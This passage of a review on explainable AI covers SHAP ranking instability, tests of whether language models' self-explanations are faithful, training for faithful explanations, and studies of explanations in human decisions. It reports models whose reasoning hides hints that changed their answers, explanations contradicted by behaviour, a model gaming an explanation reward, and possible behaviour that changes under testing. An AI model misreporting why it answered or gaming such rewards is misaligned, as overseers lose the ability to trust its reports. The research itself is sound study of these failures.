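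The argument depends mostly on the assumption that equally good models disagree about the pair, so it matters how often they do in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets (68%), they found a pair of correlated features whose order in the SHAP ranking was reversed in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20).

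The 68% figure includes every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, so it doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable or that the top feature usually changes. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and the share rises from 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93% for those with 20 or more.

A simulated lender illustrates what this could mean for applicants. Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models on them. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason for refusal depending on the model. The main reason switched most often between salary and bonus. The simulation fits the theorem better than most real applications would, since few forms split income into five similar parts.

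The ranking of two features is close to random only when the features are interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make them so. In records of 32,581 real loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable because age mattered about three times as much. In Caraker and colleagues' artificial credit data, income and debt-to-income ratio changed places in only 8% of the models despite a correlation of 0.99, although they suggest that the ranking of these two features can be close to random in lending.

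### Whether the differences between models are real

SHAP scores may change after retraining because the new model uses the features differently, so a change alone doesn't show that SHAP has failed. Spieker and colleagues tested whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models, using their sets of about equally accurate house-price and wine-quality models. They shifted one feature slightly and checked whether the prediction changed as the scores implied, which requires no list of true reasons.

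| If the scores are faithful | House prices: SHAP, LIME | Wine quality: SHAP, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6%, 6% | 26%, 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1%, 2% | 14%, 14% |
| Two models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76%, 72% | 66%, too few cases |
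| The top two features move the prediction in proportion to their scores | 51%, 33% | 70%, 69% |

The figures show how often each expectation failed. The scores usually identified a feature that mattered, but the size of a score was a poor guide to how much the feature mattered. In a further test, between 26% and 33% of the features with scores near zero still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation.

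The third row is the most relevant to retraining. SHAP ranked different features first for about one in ten pairs of models, and in most of those cases the models' behaviour didn't differ in the way the scores implied. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of these differences come from the explanation method rather than the models. LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for every model. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may miss differences between the models, and these tests can't show which.

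All of these tests change one feature at a time, so they have the same flaw as AIX360's metric. If a feature matters only in combination with another, its Shapley value can be correct and still fail the tests. The failure rates are therefore better evidence that people misread scores as the effects of changing individual features than that the calculations are wrong.

### Averaging over retrained models

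Caraker and colleagues propose stabilising rankings by training many models, averaging their SHAP scores, and allowing ties. If half of the models favour salary and half favour bonus, the two averages will be about equal. Averages are almost never exactly the same, so the analyst calls two features tied when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. The bank can then report that salary and bonus are interchangeable reasons.

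In artificial data with groups of similar features, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which pairs of features swapped ranks from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging also gave every applicant refused by the simulated lender a stable main reason, which for 12.3% of them was a tie between kinds of income. Very similar features need more models. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of two measurements of tumour size was reversed in 48% of single models and about 30% of averages over 25 models, and became stable only with 50 models.

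Besides producing ties and requiring extra training, averaging can hide what a particular model relied on. The average describes what models trained on this data tend to rely on, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know what predicts late payment. But a refused applicant wants to know about the one model that made the decision, and that model may have relied almost entirely on the bonus. To explain a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own scores next to the average, with a warning that the order could change if the bank retrained it.

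## Whether language models can report what drove their own answers

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which seems easier than computing feature scores. The reply, called a self-explanation, is in ordinary words. It takes almost no effort to get, needs no toolkit and allows follow-up questions. If a bank gave applicant 1272's file to a language model, the model might recommend a refusal and cite the short credit history and low risk estimate as reasons. A loan officer would probably accept this explanation.

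The model writes the explanation the same way it writes everything else, by choosing one likely token after another. If the explanation comes after the decision, the text the model is continuing already contains the file and the word "refuse". The model can produce a convincing reason from those two things, as could a good writer who knew nothing about the model's calculations. MYCIN could print the rule it was applying, but as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a language model has no such rule to print because its computation is highly nonlinear.

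A self-explanation might still be faithful, because the model could have learned to draw on the internal activity that produced its answer when it explains itself. Researchers mostly test this by changing the input to see what affects the answer, then comparing the result with the explanation.

### Hints that change the answer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes two well-known tests. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons.

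In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that reasoning models write out before answering shows what drove their answers. They put hints about the answer in the prompt. If a model gives one answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it, the hint made the difference, and faithful reasoning should mention it. According to the survey, the models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their reasoning.

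Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test with five kinds of hint on open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models. Averaged equally across the kinds of hint, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Counting every influenced answer equally instead raises DeepSeek's rate to 89.9%. The rate can also vary widely within one model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints that involved a grader, but only 24.2% of those that appealed to the user's opinion.

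A model can mention a hint without reporting whether it influenced the answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned an expert's hint in 56.4% of cases but chose the hinted option in only 14.5%, so most mentions must have come from cases where they didn't follow the hint. When the hint appealed to pleasing the user, models chose the hinted option in 45.5% of cases and mentioned the hint in 43.6%. A model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect acknowledgement rate without showing which hints affected its answers.

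*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It applies other tests to reasoning that fails the hint test, including one that replaces the reasoning with filler to see whether the answer depended on it. The objection is reasonable, since every explanation leaves something out. But a hint that reversed the answer is a serious omission, because it is what someone checking the answer would most want to know.

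Another limitation of hint tests is that they work only on models that fall for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models stop falling for hints as they improve, so the tests become uninformative for the best ones.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. Their test has four steps:

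1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar case in the same dataset that differs in no more than two facts, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the new case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

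The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.27. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. The same 0.08 gain would give a score of 0.80 if accuracy started at 0.90, so readers should consider the two accuracies along with the score.

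Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff who might leave a company, and moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors, four of them from the 18. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table shows five of the tested models, and its last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading because all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

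| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models explained themselves worst, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, scored highest. Letting a model reason for longer before answering also made little difference. Some of the errors were unavoidable, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen 3 32B scored 35.6%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%.

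Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Any confident explanation, even an unfaithful one, might have had some of this effect. Stronger predictors make this mistake less often and gained less, about 5 percentage points compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. A careful human reader might gain even less, or might notice things that these predictors missed.

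Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would work as well by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. But in every family, other models' explanations achieved at least 88% of the gain that self-explanations did, so most of what helped the predictors was available to any competent model that saw the question and the answer.

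The averages also don't show some bad failures. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here.

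Moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, while diabetes had the highest, at 42.8%. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a predictor would have done better without its explanations. But the researchers didn't find that explanations generally concealed social bias. For income predictions, explanations were more often misleading if the new person differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age.

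### Asking a model to change its own answer

A refused applicant could also ask a language model what would have changed its decision, and check the reply by giving the model the changed input. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models this way in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Each model classified a film review or a pair of sentences, edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited text.

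Larger models made edits that worked much more often. The correlation between a model's size and the share of its edits that worked was 0.87, and that share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the answer.

In one version of the test, the model had to name the key evidence before editing it. This made its edits smaller and closer to what people had marked, but the edits changed its answer less often, so the explanations were more plausible and less faithful. A bank that asked a model to state its main reasons before suggesting changes might get the same result.

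A successful edit is still weak evidence that a model can report what drove its own answer. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review would reverse almost any language model's answer, so a model can find that edit from general patterns in reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't test whether another model could have made the edits equally well.

### Training on answers from interpretability methods

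All these tests take models as they are, but researchers have also tried to train models to explain themselves better. TED and the e-SNLI networks learned from reasons that people wrote or approved, so they learned what a person would say. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use facts about the model instead. They first run experiments on a model to find out how it works, and then train a copy of it to predict the results. They ask three types of question:

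- *What does this part of the internal activity represent?* If a pattern of activity appears when the text mentions Tokyo, New York or Paris, the right answer might be "city names".
- *What would happen if part of the internal activity changed?* The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", but insert some of its activity from "Rome is the capital of". The trained copy has to predict whether the output will change, and to what.
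- *What would happen without this part of the input?* The input is a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A". The trained copy has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The table compares a model trained to explain itself, a different model of similar size trained on the same material, and the original model without this training. The first column gives a score out of 100 for how closely the descriptions match the reference descriptions. The other two columns give the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

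| Explainer | Internal patterns | Changed activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained | 76.2 | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Different model, trained | 70.3 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Same model, untrained | 40.1 | 5.0 | 8.9 |

For the first type of question, Li and colleagues also tried a method that copies the description of the most similar pattern in the training data. It scored 58.5, so the trained model had learned more than a list of examples. On the hint questions, the untrained model predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers did change. This suggests that how accurately a model reports the effect of hints depends heavily on whether it has been trained to do so.

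Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two rows to *privileged access*, information about a model's own workings that an outsider can't get. They acknowledge that the copy isn't strictly explaining itself, because it explains the original model, which stays fixed while training changes the copy.

The results on internal patterns can also be explained without self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B, an older model from the same family, did as well as the explained model itself, with a score of 77.0. A 70-billion-parameter model from that family scored 63.9, and 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' internal activity. Similar internal activity apparently helps because the explainer can read the pattern without translation. The hint questions are better evidence of self-knowledge because they consist entirely of words, and the explained model outscored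 the outside model on them by 25 points.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Li and colleagues' training teaches a model to answer specific questions about itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, try to improve the explanations that a model gives in its own words. They insert a factor into a question, such as a stray adverb or the sentence "My teacher believes the answer is A". They then check whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentions the factor. The reward is 1 if both happened or neither did, and 0 otherwise:

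| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Factor didn't change the answer | 0 | 1 |

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many explanations and those that earn rewards become more likely. Mentioning every factor wouldn't work, because in half of the training cases the factor made no difference.

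They measure success by the correlation between influence and mention across all cases. Suppose the factor changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the explanations mention it in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is

$$\frac{40\cdot 40-10\cdot 10}{\sqrt{50\cdot 50\cdot 50\cdot 50}}=0.6$$

A value of 0 would mean that mentions were unrelated to influence, and 1 would mean that they matched it perfectly. The table shows results for two models with eight billion parameters each. "New tasks" are datasets that weren't used in training.

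| Inserted factor | Model | Before training | After training | After training, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | Llama 3.1 | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Someone's opinion | Qwen3 | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Random word | Llama 3.1 | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen3 | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

Before training, the models' explanations were almost useless for identifying which opinions had influenced their answers. Training improved the explanations a lot on familiar tasks. The improvement carried over well to new tasks in only one row of the results, although Cheah and colleagues describe the method as generalising well. Almost none of the improvement carried over with random words.

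Training on one kind of factor also did little to improve models' reports about the other. The clearest sign of transfer was a correlation of 0.178 for Llama. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about whether this came from training on random words and testing on opinions or the reverse. Qwen3 showed no comparable effect.

They also used supervised training to teach models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a factor had changed their answers. The models learned this quite well on familiar tasks, with correlations above 0.5. But when they had to explain their answers in their own words, they still didn't mention the factors, and often gave generic explanations. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence when asked about it and still leave it out of its explanations, so an applicant would have to know which factor to ask about.

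One of the paper's examples shows an obvious weakness in the reward. The question says that Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and asks what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one option made Llama switch to another, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would want to be concise, "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't indicate that "tutorially" affected the answer, but it earned the full reward because it contained the word. Cheah and colleagues also checked for simpler ways to earn the reward. The models didn't copy long stretches of the question, but their explanations became shorter, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant.

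The advantage over human-written reasons is clearest with the bank whose model used postcodes but gave the reason "insufficient income". Training on the officers' reasons rewards that explanation. Under Cheah and colleagues' reward, a trainer would change the postcode, see the decision change, and reward the model only if its explanation mentioned the postcode. But this works only if someone thinks of varying the postcode. It also doesn't make the decisions fairer, because even a perfectly trained model would still refuse northerners over their postcodes and give that as the reason.

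### Explanations of a model that has since changed

Training changes a model's behaviour, which complicates using that behaviour as the standard. Cheah and colleagues identified the influential factors before training and didn't update the list. A factor that changed the original model's answer may not change the trained model's, so part of the measured improvement could have come from the answers shifting to fit the list.

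Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem directly. They trained a model to explain the answers of its earlier self, and added a penalty for changing those answers:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{explanation}}+\lambda\,\text{loss}_{\text{drift}}$$

The answers still drifted a little, so the old and new versions of the model sometimes behaved differently, and an explanation could then match only one of them. The training examples all described the old version, so a model that had merely memorised them should have described that version too. But of the explanations that matched either version in these cases, 79% matched the new one for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old version better.

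They also changed the model's internal activity at many points and measured how much each change affected the answer and how much it affected the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The model trained with the penalty therefore seems to use much of the same internal processing to answer and to explain. This is some of the best evidence that training can teach more than imitation, although the internal test covered only the questions with hints. It also suggests that an outdated list like Cheah and colleagues' may do less harm than expected, if the model's answers don't change too much.

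### From planted hints to ordinary behaviour

Most of this training uses factors that researchers planted, but a bank or hospital needs explanations of ordinary answers. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on both kinds of case in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their method rewards a model's reasoning if a second model can use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state openly what influenced the answer, and trains on the new version.

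Training improved the second model's ability to detect the influence of planted cues, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", by 35 points. It improved predictions by only 2 points for more general changes, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most. The improvement on planted cues also didn't extend to those that opposed an answer instead of supporting one. The general questions may be harder, because the researchers chose ones on which the two models disagreed. Still, a large improvement on planted cues is a poor predictor of how much the same training will help elsewhere.

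Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was shown a short piece of code defining a function with two inputs called "max" and "min", and it described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers' program renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model, which few people would have guessed from its answer.

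Each investigation produced some edits that changed the model's behaviour a lot and others that changed it little or not at all. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on a different source of prompts and on planted hints, which weren't in the training data. They generalised much more broadly than earlier work had found. But the trained models only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task and saw only the conversation.

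Training the models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. With planted hints, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model didn't improve. When the task was to predict the models' ordinary behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

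### Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. They trained each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about itself and on data about the other. A model with such access should predict itself better than the other model can after the same training, but neither model did.

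This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, where a model predicted the effect of removing a hint much better than an outsider did. A difference between the tasks could explain the conflict. A model can predict its answer without the hint by working out the question again while ignoring the hint. It has an advantage over another model here because it draws on the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes that would produce the actual answer. This method is harder to use for predicting whether new input names would remove a coding error, because the model has to detect an influence that it would normally miss.

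Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same possibility about an earlier experiment. They argue that a model that reruns its own computation has privileged access but isn't observing its own internal states. In their view, introspection also requires the model to represent those states as its own, as a person does when they notice that their answer was a guess. They point out that classifying the mood of a sentence also depends on internal states, but nobody would call it introspection.

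Singh and colleagues also rechecked two experiments that seemed to show introspection. In the first, models had learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well, so the models could have succeeded without inside information. In the second, Anthropic had inserted a concept into the internal activity of its Claude models, which sometimes detected the interference. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the same Claude model, so they used four open-weight models and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported interference in that condition too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than the interference itself.

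*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models also can't predict the setting that controls their own randomness any better than they can predict another model's. It concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable. That seems right, and it fits the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found.

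Whether a model has privileged access to the causes of its own answers matters less to most users than it may seem, because a correct explanation is useful even if another model could have written it. Such access matters most when nobody outside the model can work out the cause, which is also when the model's explanation is hardest to check.

### Faithful or only consistent

A high score on these tests shows that a model's explanations agree with its behaviour, but they might agree even if the explanations report nothing about how the model reached its answers. Suppose a model predicts heart disease in a 60-year-old and explains that age is a major risk factor. It may be repeating what it learned from medical texts, without drawing on anything that happened when it made the prediction. But the same texts also shaped its predictions, so it predicts no disease in an otherwise identical 40-year-old,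 and the explanation passes the test.

In such a case the explanation is right about what matters, and a patient or doctor may not care how the model arrived at it. But when an answer depends on something no textbook would mention, such as a user's opinion, the name of an input or the sex of the people in front of a car, an explanation based on general knowledge would leave out the real cause. Reliance on general knowledge would explain why other models' explanations are nearly as good as a model's own, why scores are much higher for diabetes than for moral dilemmas, and why untrained models rarely report hints. None of the studies tests this directly, though.

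Cheah and colleagues cite work by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who argue that many supposed measures of faithfulness only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same self-explanations with two published measures of faithfulness and found that the measures could differ substantially on which were the most faithful. A developer who calls a model's explanations "faithful" therefore tells readers little without naming the test.

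Unlike tests of behaviour, tests of internal activity such as Guo and colleagues' can show whether an answer and its explanation share a cause. So far they cover only simple explanations by fairly small models. Mayne and colleagues note that their score is an average and comes from settings where models had no clear reason to misreport. It can't show how a model would explain itself if its training had given it such a reason.

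As with feature scores and taught reasons, a bank can at least test a self-explanation by changing the fact it cites and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues' full investigations try between 5 and 15 edits and cost about one or two dollars each. A self-explanation can therefore suggest what to test, though nobody should rely on it alone. But some possible causes can't be edited out of a prompt. For example, there may be no single word to remove if someone suspects that a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

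## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

A loan officer who reads why a model classed applicant 1272 as "Bad" still has to decide whether to agree. Many organisations keep a person in this role to catch the model's mistakes, and explanations are supposed to make those mistakes easier to see. Researchers have tested this by giving people a model's advice with and without explanations and counting how often they decide correctly. In most of these experiments, people who saw explanations did not do measurably better than people who saw only the advice, and in several they were more likely to follow wrong advice. Explanations helped most clearly in a set of experiments where they gave people a quick way to check the model's answer.

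### Liking, trusting, predicting, relying and deciding

An experiment of this kind can measure at least five things:

- *Liking the explanation*, for example by rating it as clear or convincing.
- *Trusting the model*, an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.
- *Predicting the model*, or simulatability, which researchers can also measure with language models as the observers.
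- *Relying on the model appropriately*, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
- *Deciding correctly*, whether or not the decision agrees with the model.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust from reliance because people report trust but show reliance through their actions. For example, an officer with a hundred files to clear may follow a model despite distrusting it.

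An explanation that improves one measure may not change another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning much better, but the stories didn't change how often they agreed with the model.

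Questionnaires can't show whether explanations help people make better decisions. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found links between how explainable they thought AI was, how well they felt they understood it, how much they trusted it and how much they relied on it. According to the paper, such answers can't show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate. To find that out, researchers have to check people's decisions.

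### How reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer has to approve or refuse each one. These made-up figures show what an explanation might do:

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
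| Advice with explanation | 66 | 14 | 80 | 72 |

The officer follows the model 12 more times with explanations. Six of those are improvements and six are new mistakes, so the number of correct decisions doesn't change. A bank that measured only reliance, or only trust, would think the explanations had improved the officer's decisions.

For a choice between two options, the officer's accuracy is

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

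where *p* is the model's accuracy, *a* is the share of right advice that the officer follows, and *b* is the share of wrong advice that the officer follows, which is the rate of overreliance. In the table, *a* rises by 7.5 percentage points and *b* by 30. Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so the two changes cancel out.

The formula also shows how an experiment can make explanations look better than they are. If a model is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more will usually raise their accuracy, even if they have stopped evaluating its advice. In this example, an officer who followed every piece of advice would make 80 correct decisions, more than in either row of the table.

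*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in every earlier study it compared, people with a model did worse than the model would have done alone. In one of these studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% when given a model's predictions with explanations, while the model alone was 87.0% accurate.

It is also hard to tell whether wrong advice misled the officer, who might have made the same mistake without it. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 dealt with this by asking people for a decision before and after showing them the advice. Researchers can then count how often right advice corrects a wrong first answer and how often people keep a right first answer despite wrong advice.

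### People who could see how a simple model worked

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of an interpretable model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight and whether people saw the weight on each feature or a black box. Every group saw the same apartments and predictions.

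The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model, and used apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. After ten practice apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

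The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model was wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored how unusual it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this error less than people who were given a black box. They also made worse estimates than the black-box group for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where people with no model did best.

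The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, closer to typical US prices, and got much the same results. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew that a model was involved. This allowed the researchers to measure the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where *u₁* is the person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u₂* is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $600,000 to $800,000 after a prediction of $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the eight-feature black box. However, people with visible models corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

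In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of a visible model almost disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect information overload. People busy with the model's arithmetic may not have noticed the strange bathrooms. In the first two experiments, the visible model with eight features led to the least accurate guesses about the model and the least accurate price estimates, which also fits this explanation.

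These results weaken one argument for readable models, which is that users will catch a model's errors. They don't affect the argument that the model's builders can catch them, since builders have more time and know what to look for.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem with the earlier studies by choosing examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They earned bonuses for accuracy, and in the review tasks they couldn't earn the largest bonuses by copying the model. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

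Everyone who had a model's help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw explanations. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the model. In other versions, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrase. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments adapted from a test preparation book or written by the researchers in the same style.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they reached 88%, which wasn't significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or logic questions either.

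Splitting the results by whether the model's advice was right showed why. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were so obvious that people learned to ignore it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people the case for the runner-up answer when the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since somebody who doubts the model still has to work out the right answer. Still, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the assistance useful when it included hand-picked phrases of this kind, compared with 57% when it showed only the model's confidence.

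In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), people made decisions about real datasets with no model, with its prediction, or with its prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. People could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, but explanations didn't make them significantly better at it.

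Technical training doesn't necessarily protect people from this. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. That could do more harm than one officer's mistake, because a data scientist who approves a bad model exposes every later applicant to it.

### Explanations that make an answer quick to check

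Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think people accept bad advice when the effort of checking it outweighs what they gain from being right. People then have no reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as long as solving the original problem. This would account for many of the disappointing results, because reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much work as answering the question.

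They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could spot the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. On 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, explanations made no measurable difference to overreliance, but they reduced it on 50-by-50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand. The explanations also made people more accurate, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

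The form of the explanation also mattered. In the second study, 170 more people got the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people with the highlighted path and about as much as people with no explanation.

The third study made mistakes almost impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth study, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

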